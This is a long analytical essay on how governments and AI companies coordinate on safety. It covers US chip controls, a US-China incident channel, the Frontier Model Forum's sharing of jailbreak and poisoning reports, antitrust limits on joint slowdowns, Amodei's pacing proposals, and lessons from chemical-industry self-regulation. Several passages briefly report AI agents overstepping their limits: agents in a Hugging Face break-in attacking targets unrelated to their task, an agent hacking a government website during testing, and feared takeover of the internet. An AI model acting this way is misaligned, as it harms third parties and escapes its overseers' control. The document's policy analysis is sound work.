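Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips. It had already banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule took effect immediately, and Tang reports that it came out on the day Trump left for Asia.

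Events may explain the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Members of Congress had also been pressing for tighter controls on remote access since the previous year.

The press release in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore drafting a restriction on China's access to computing power while he was setting up the AI dialogue with China. The two policies are unlikely to have come from rival factions, and the administration seems to have seen no contradiction in pursuing both.

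Bessent defended the combination, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He saw competition as unrelated to the agreement on military decisions. He also played down the effect of the sales ban, saying China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own.

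The chip controls also help explain why the United States has little interest in a wider agreement. A treaty limiting how fast countries develop AI would bind American companies as well as Chinese ones, while export controls slow only China, and Washington can impose them without anyone's consent. As long as American officials believe the controls work, they have an easier alternative to mutual restraint. If China agreed to hold back while the controls remained, it could fall behind permanently.

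The channel has so far survived this friction. Xi still called for more communication on AI safety three days after the new rule took effect, even though loosening the chip controls had been one of his main requests in September. Either government would gain little by suspending a hotline, but a deeper agreement might have collapsed because either could have retaliated by suspending burdensome obligations.

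### A club for supply chains

In the same week, the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, 2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the initiative India had joined in February. The aim is to protect the technologies and supply networks that AI depends on, and to help members recover quickly when supplies fail.

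*미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report, has the most detailed list of members. It names nine signatories: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign the following week. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) also gives a total of nine, but Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) gives ten. One more government may have signed between the reports.

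The members promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technologies that could give hostile actors a large military or intelligence advantage. News reports all present the pact as a response to China, though the quoted passage doesn't name it. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

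Pax Silica's immediate demands on members are therefore modest, like those of the declarations that included China, but members might gain more from it. A government loses nothing by declining to sign a promise that AI should benefit humanity, while membership of Pax Silica could bring more secure supplies and better standing with the United States, which decides who may buy advanced American chips. This is probably a strong reason to join for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are building large data centres with those chips, although neither government has described its decision that way.

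Countries in the club can also join broader efforts. Britain and Japan each signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration that month. A government without a large frontier industry can join every group that admits it, but the United States and China each lead a group that the other has not joined.

### Beijing's objection

China has long objected that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development. Xi criticised trade protectionism, a more general version of the complaint, on the first day of the Asia-Pacific summit. Two months earlier, Pakistan, a friend of China, had applied the complaint to AI safety, telling the Security Council that nobody should use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls.

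Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries. No major Western democracy is a member. China has presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. This directly addresses the concern about fairness to poorer countries that Blomquist and colleagues raised. The organisation also gives China a group in which it can set the agenda.

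The objection has some force as an argument about safety, because restricting access can leave defenders worse off. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his staff responded to the July break-in, they first tried closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open model from China. His example concerns access to finished models, however, and is much weaker evidence that the United States should sell China the chips to train new ones.

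American officials reply that the same chips could improve Chinese weapons and hacking tools. Both governments may be right about each other, since the United States does want to keep its lead and China would gain militarily from better chips. This makes a safety agreement that covers computing power unlikely, because neither government would believe that the other's motive was safety.

### Did the appeal to a shared danger change anything?

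The argument that AI safety benefits everyone was common in September 2026. Amodei told the Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone", and Yoshua Bengio argued for AI that remains demonstrably under human control. The next day, Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control". Roytburg noticed that Xi's words closely matched those of the speakers in New York.

Xi probably didn't take the phrase from them, since China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, already called for AI to remain under human control. The Security Council session also can't have inspired the incident channel. Governments had planned the AI talks by July, and Bessent was working on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the session.

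The two governments' effort to calm relations after a trade war may have mattered more, and the AI agreement was one item in a package. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the September summit also produced a longer trade truce, lower tariffs on some goods, Chinese purchases of American coal and a planned memorandum on communication between the two militaries in a crisis. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the agency that the working-level contacts looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". An AI channel fits that effort even if neither leader worries much about losing control of AI.

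Alarm about the technology may still have helped put AI on the list. Recent hacking incidents had shown how an agent could cause harm that nobody ordered, which is the problem a hotline addresses. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute. She thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's value for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". On this view, the shared danger got the two governments to talk but was too weak to make them accept limits.

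The form of the agreement suggests that the United States and China had a narrower aim than global safety. A warning that goes only to Washington or Beijing protects the two countries from a conflict with each other, but it does nothing for third countries, whose computers are also at risk. Australia would have needed a different channel when an OpenAI agent hacked one of its government websites during testing, because the incident involved neither Chinese systems nor any danger of a clash with China.

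American officials have also used the language of shared responsibility to describe a mechanism that China can't join. Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state who promoted the San Francisco Declaration, called it historic because the partners had agreed to treat the security of AI technology and its infrastructure as a shared endeavour. His wording is close to that of the global declarations, but he was describing a benefit shared among the members.

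A government's decision to accept a burden it had previously refused would be better evidence that the argument had changed its position. In New Delhi, the United States signed after the text had become less demanding. In September, both powers accepted a channel that left their AI programmes untouched. The signatories of the Call for Control went further on paper, but they have not yet had to fund a new body or obey it.

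The channel will soon face an easier test. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If officials kept the channel open after the truce lapsed, that would suggest that both governments value it for more than its part in the trade bargain.

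## Rivals coordinating directly: the Frontier Model Forum and offers to slow down

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 carries warnings between competing governments. Eighteen months earlier, leading American AI companies had agreed to a similar exchange among themselves through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They have found it much easier to share warnings than to slow down together, partly because of competition law and partly because holding back a product gives rivals an advantage, which sending a warning usually doesn't.

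### A club for warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reports that, at launch, members had to develop and deploy frontier models, be dedicated to making them safe, take part in joint projects and be willing to share research and information. Outsiders can easily check only the first condition, which excludes most of the industry.

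In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about risks peculiar to frontier AI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or tamper with models, and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, hack computers or act on its own

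Sharing is voluntary. The forum spent about a year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The system was running by February 2026, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. But the full agreement is not public, as an online comment points out (*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*), so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or what happens to one that never contributes.

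Shared warnings are a club good because all members can use them and can keep them from everyone else. Suppose each of six members finds one serious jailbreak a month that also works on the others' models. Reporting it takes 1 unit of effort, and each report is worth 2 units to each company that receives it. A member that contributes uses 1 unit of effort and gets five reports worth 10 units in total, so it gains 9 units a month, while a company outside the club gets nothing.

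This gives companies a reason to join but not to contribute. A member that shares nothing still receives reports worth 10 and avoids the loss of 1 from sharing. But in a group of six, the others would probably notice and could stop sharing with that member.

A promise to hold back a product is harder to reward in this way. Rivals that carry on also get the extra safety, and they may take the company's customers too. Exchanging warnings is useful even if only two companies are willing to start, but a slowdown by only two may just help a third, so it needs something like a minimum participation rule. Reports on capabilities of concern fall in between, because a company that warns its rivals about what its new model can do also tells them how far ahead it is.

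Meta, which refused the EU code, was willing to join a body in which companies confide in each other and not in a regulator.

xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers were not members when the companies signed the agreement. Their absence weakens the protection for everyone, since an attacker who can't use one model can try another. A Chinese member would be difficult for the forum to accommodate, because the companies exchange details of weaknesses that a hostile government could exploit. That objection doesn't apply to xAI or Mistral, and neither appears to have explained why it stayed out.

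In its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), the forum calls for clearer legal protections to encourage developers to share information responsibly with each other and with governments.

### What competition law forbids

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. Lawyers call these "naked restraints" because they usually have no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts judge most other cooperation between rivals under the "rule of reason", asking whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

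Safety is a hard defence to make under this test. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the defence because the rule of reason does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes models dangerous.

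The legal risk therefore depends mainly on whether companies give up their freedom to compete.

| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of attacks and jailbreaks | Low, if companies leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Joint safety research or common test methods | Usually low, since each company still decides what to sell and when |
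| A common safety standard | Higher if the standard shuts out smaller rivals or limits what members may build |
| An agreement to delay releases or cap training | High, because it resembles a limit on output |
| One company delaying on its own | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Delays that a law requires | Low, because the government has made the decision |

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

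Conditional promises to slow down work well in models of an AI race, but they are legally riskier than unconditional ones. In 2004 an executive of Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its main rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, without having to show that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled the case. A developer that publicly offers to delay a model if a named rival does the same is not discussing prices, but its lawyers would probably still raise the Valassis case as a concern.

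EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition. It makes an exception if an agreement improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Until 2004 companies could ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement, but now they have to judge for themselves whether the exception applies. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the Commission has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that offers less protection than an exemption.

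### New rules, so far mostly proposed

The American agencies issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Congress has considered a narrower fix. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill to give an antitrust exemption to AI developers that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported legislation because they thought legal uncertainty could deter legitimate security work. Senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to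 defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but it was not law by mid-September.

By then the companies wanted more than permission to share threat reports. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety. Constantin explains that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Within weeks, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their lead.

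Enforcers were also wary. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption from competition law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The EU's top competition official argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about the companies' plans before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

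In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition experts whether a slowdown agreed for safety reasons needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One expert recalled "a long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the big developers had shown they lack the incentive to be safe, and wanted regulation instead of agreements between companies.

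### A real barrier or a convenient one?

Antitrust law has complicated the sharing of warnings but hasn't prevented it. The forum's members needed their lawyers' help to define the scope of their agreement, but they signed it without an exemption and have used it since. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, also thinks companies have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

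A joint slowdown is different. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's request, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) were facing a lawsuit that accused them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The suit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, since anybody can file a weak case, but it shows that even public statements of support can lead to legal costs. In the United States, plaintiffs who win a competition case can collect three times their losses, and a business review letter would not stop them from suing. The guidance that most of the Chamber's experts prefer would therefore leave some of the risk.

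Critics see a commercial motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking and could save the leaders a great deal of money on computing power. A leading company would therefore have reason to want one whether or not it worried about safety.

Competition law does not stop a company from acting alone or from asking Congress to slow all companies down. Amodei has done both, so his request for a waiver is harder to dismiss as an excuse. A company that blames the law but opposes mandatory limits and takes no steps of its own deserves less benefit of the doubt.

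### Amodei's plan

Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

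Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are good enough to study, so an extra year or two would be valuable.

He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
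- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The evaluators help outsiders see whether a company keeps its word, which they cannot do with most voluntary pledges. Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges and laptops, and can publish what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such evaluators, a company that promised to slow down would have to trust its rivals' descriptions of their own training runs.

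The plan depends on the United States staying ahead of China. Amodei wants developers to use the American lead to gain time, and wants to keep export controls so that the lead lasts. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moved from agreements between companies towards legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. He also wants the government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Amodei would let individual states pass stricter rules and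 would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

These proposals would solve the problem rivals face in the ten-developer example, because no company in the United States could gain by staying out. They would also make an exemption from competition law less important, but they would have neither effect in China.

### What Anthropic did without waiting

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large collection of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic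 would wait longer if necessary.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

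Anthropic had also listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement. A listed company that misleads investors about its main product risks a lawsuit, so the statement is better evidence than the same words would have been a year earlier. But the statement could be accurate even if the delay did the company little harm. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by publishing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision.

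### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how far each of these measures would delay certain milestones. The forecasts come from a model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of the work. The results vary widely between runs, so the figures below are medians.

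| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |

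On this estimate, the pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods and apply them when the run begins. A waiting period gains more time because it slows the cycle in which each AI model helps build the next, and the effect accumulates. Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

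The estimate covers only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive, not the benefit of better security and alignment, which were Anthropic's reasons for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive no later. The 14-day figures also assume that Anthropic continues an experiment it has only just started.

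Even so, the estimate shows why one company's restraint is a poor substitute for an agreement. Anthropic may lose up to six weeks against its rivals, while the world gains a few days. This is the usual problem with contributing alone to a public good. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, however, the leader lost little by slowing down alone.

Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals but considers the plan inadequate. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about who has to join, because American companies and their government could slow down for a year or two on their own, but an agreement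 to slow down for much longer cannot work without China.

### How rivals answered

The September essay got a quick response. The four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI posted, "Dario is right." OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days earlier, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Mills adds that OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards on 21 September.

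According to Huamani, other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety on their own. Mills quoted critics who suspected that the proposals were partly meant to keep out smaller rivals. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

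The companies matched each other on evaluators, the easier step. Evaluators take up staff time and may find something embarrassing, but they don't keep a product off the market. No rival appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's in the first days after the November essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI as also wanting to pace, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post claimed that safety problems in the autumn had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount. But an involuntary slowdown would be weak evidence of OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, and after only a few days it is too soon to judge anyone's reply.

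Besides agreement, Amodei relies on a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and customers and others copy them to keep up. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practices. Safety then works somewhat like a member benefit, because a company gets the recruits only if it adopts the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's approach draws rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify this, especially since Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

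### Permission to do less if a rival does

Several developers' safety frameworks take rivals' conduct into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is broader, stating that the company may follow some of its own recommendations only if others across the field adopt similar ones.

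Anthropic's policy has moved further from promising to stop alone. By October 2024, the policy still included its original promise to pause, but it also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version dropped the original promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower promise to delay development when the company had a significant lead.

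In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause alone, and in November it delayed a training run alone. The two decisions are compatible because Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in November. But rivals can't predict what the company will do from one voluntary delay as they could from a rule, because it remains free to choose differently next time.

Supporters can point out that these clauses are honest. A company under heavy commercial pressure might weaken its safeguards anyway, and a published condition at least lets governments know what would lead it to do so. The argument about added risk is also sound in some cases. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same answer in another model protects few people. Han and colleagues' model of a race also partly supports making precautions conditional on a rival's promise.

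One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives illustrative numbers for the related argument against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of a good outcome. But a rival with equal confidence in itself can reach the same conclusion, so both carry on even if each would prefer that they slow down together.

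In practice, the clauses also work only to lower safeguards. Suppose five developers rate their safeguards at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20 out of 100. If each of the first four lowers its safeguards to just above the weakest, all five end up near 20. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other company would not prevent this, though its condition on overall risk might. A clause that also required a company to raise its safeguards when rivals did would be better evidence that it wants to cooperate.

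The argument about added risk also doesn't apply equally to every danger. A second model that provides the same weapon recipe may add little risk, but a second AI system escaping its developer's control is a separate danger. Weakening safeguards is also an odd way to punish a careless rival, because it may remove the rival's competitive advantage but much of the harm falls on the public. By contrast, Europe aimed its threatened retaliatory tariffs over American steel at the country that had broken the rules.

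The clauses are therefore easiest to defend for misuse that a rival's model already makes possible, and hard to defend for loss of control. Much depends on who decides whether a rival's safeguards are weaker, because a company that wants to release a product has an interest in finding that they are. Evaluators working inside several developers could compare safeguards more fairly, but the developer most likely to trigger such a clause is also the least likely to have given them access.

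## Older programmes in which joining has been measured

AI safety pledges have existed for only about three years and have a few dozen members at most, so researchers cannot say with much statistical confidence who joins them or what joining changes. Older programmes offer better evidence. Two voluntary schemes for reducing pollution had enough companies inside and outside for researchers to compare the groups. Every eligible company or country eventually joined the American nuclear operators' institute and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, so the same comparison is not possible there, but both are worth studying for what persuaded reluctant members to join.

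### Responsible Care: a pledge that dirtier companies joined

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to follow them. Trade associations rarely impose such codes, and Jennifer Nash, who studied them, found them only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

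The codes listed what a company had to do but did not specify how much pollution it had to cut. Each company chose its own targets, much as developers chose their own risk thresholds after Seoul, and assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

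King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using a federal inventory to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The sample included 130 programme members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

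Companies that were large, well known, or made little besides chemicals were more likely to join. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that such companies had more to learn from other members, and that membership gave them some protection from blame. After an accident, a member could point to the codes as evidence that it had taken care. Alternatively, members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully.

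The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members deserve less credit than the programme's publicity suggests. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox wonder whether the programme led non-members to improve more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

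King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse. In the years after the programme began, members' performance relative to similar plants improved more slowly than non-members' did. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did.

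### Separating the programme from the companies that chose it

A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead because the plants that join may already differ from those that don't (a selection effect). Suppose that, without a programme, plants with old equipment would cut emissions by 1% a year and modern plants by 4%. If only the old plants join, and the programme adds 2 percentage points to their annual cut, members cut emissions by 3% a year and non-members by 4%. The programme has worked, but the comparison makes it look harmful. If only the modern plants had joined, the comparison would have overstated its benefit.

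Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly affecting the plant they were studying. If regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, which would make its plant in Louisiana a member too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't by itself change emissions in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. The method fails if a company passes cleaner technology from one plant to another.

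Their published results, which cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, are worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no average change in pollution for a given level of output, and increases of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper found that the average member became cleaner.

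For accidents, by contrast, the same two economists estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

One explanation for both findings is that members worked harder to prevent explosions, which make the news, than to prevent a slow rise in routine emissions, which would appear in a government database. If AI companies also focus on what the public would notice, a pledge may do more to prevent embarrassing public incidents than to improve practices outsiders can't see, such as protecting model weights.

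### A benefit that outsiders shared

An accident at one chemical company also lowered the share prices of companies that were not involved. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured this effect in the days after an accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and it became negligible once Responsible Care existed.

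So the programme protected the industry, even though its effect on pollution was poor. But it protected non-members' shares as much as members'. Since companies could get this benefit without joining, it can't explain why particular companies joined, except perhaps the largest, which had so much at stake that they might have paid for it anyway.

Nobody seems to have measured this kind of spillover for AI. Researchers could try now that Anthropic, like several of its rivals, is publicly traded. However, an incident at one developer might barely move the share price of a company as diversified as Google's parent, Alphabet.

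### What outside certification added

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties, and outsiders who know enough to apply them. The trade association partly met these conditions from 2005, when it began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest improvement, but that explanation is less convincing for emissions, which plants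 report every year.

The most likely reason is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for managing its environmental risks, and a company can have an excellent system but modest goals. The White House Accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness. Its auditors check that a developer's controls work but, as far as reporters have described the terms, not that the developer's models are below any common level of risk.

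Like the chemical industry of 1989, AI has a reputation that companies share, targets that they set for themselves, and competition law that makes it hard for a trade body to punish its members. But AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions inventory. If American law had not required factories to publish their emissions, Responsible Care might still have a good reputation. King and Lenox point out that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible".

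### ISO 14001: a certificate that may have worked

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard published in 1996 by the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. A facility that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way of correcting problems. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. In the early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

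Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat the certificate's reputation as a club good, a benefit shared only by members. A facility could adopt the same practices without a certificate, but neighbours and regulators would have to take its word for it. Regulators they interviewed valued the certificate, though few would have given its holders an automatic pass.

Their study covered 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 had certified by the end of 2001. Facilities that had obeyed the rules some of the time in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to certify than those that had always or never obeyed them. The cleanest facilities were the least likely to certify. Frequent rather than rare inspections raised the chance of certifying from 1.9% to 2.6%, and a better-educated neighbourhood raised it from 1.6% to 3.0%. Protecting companies from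 penalties for violations that their own audits uncovered had no detectable effect.

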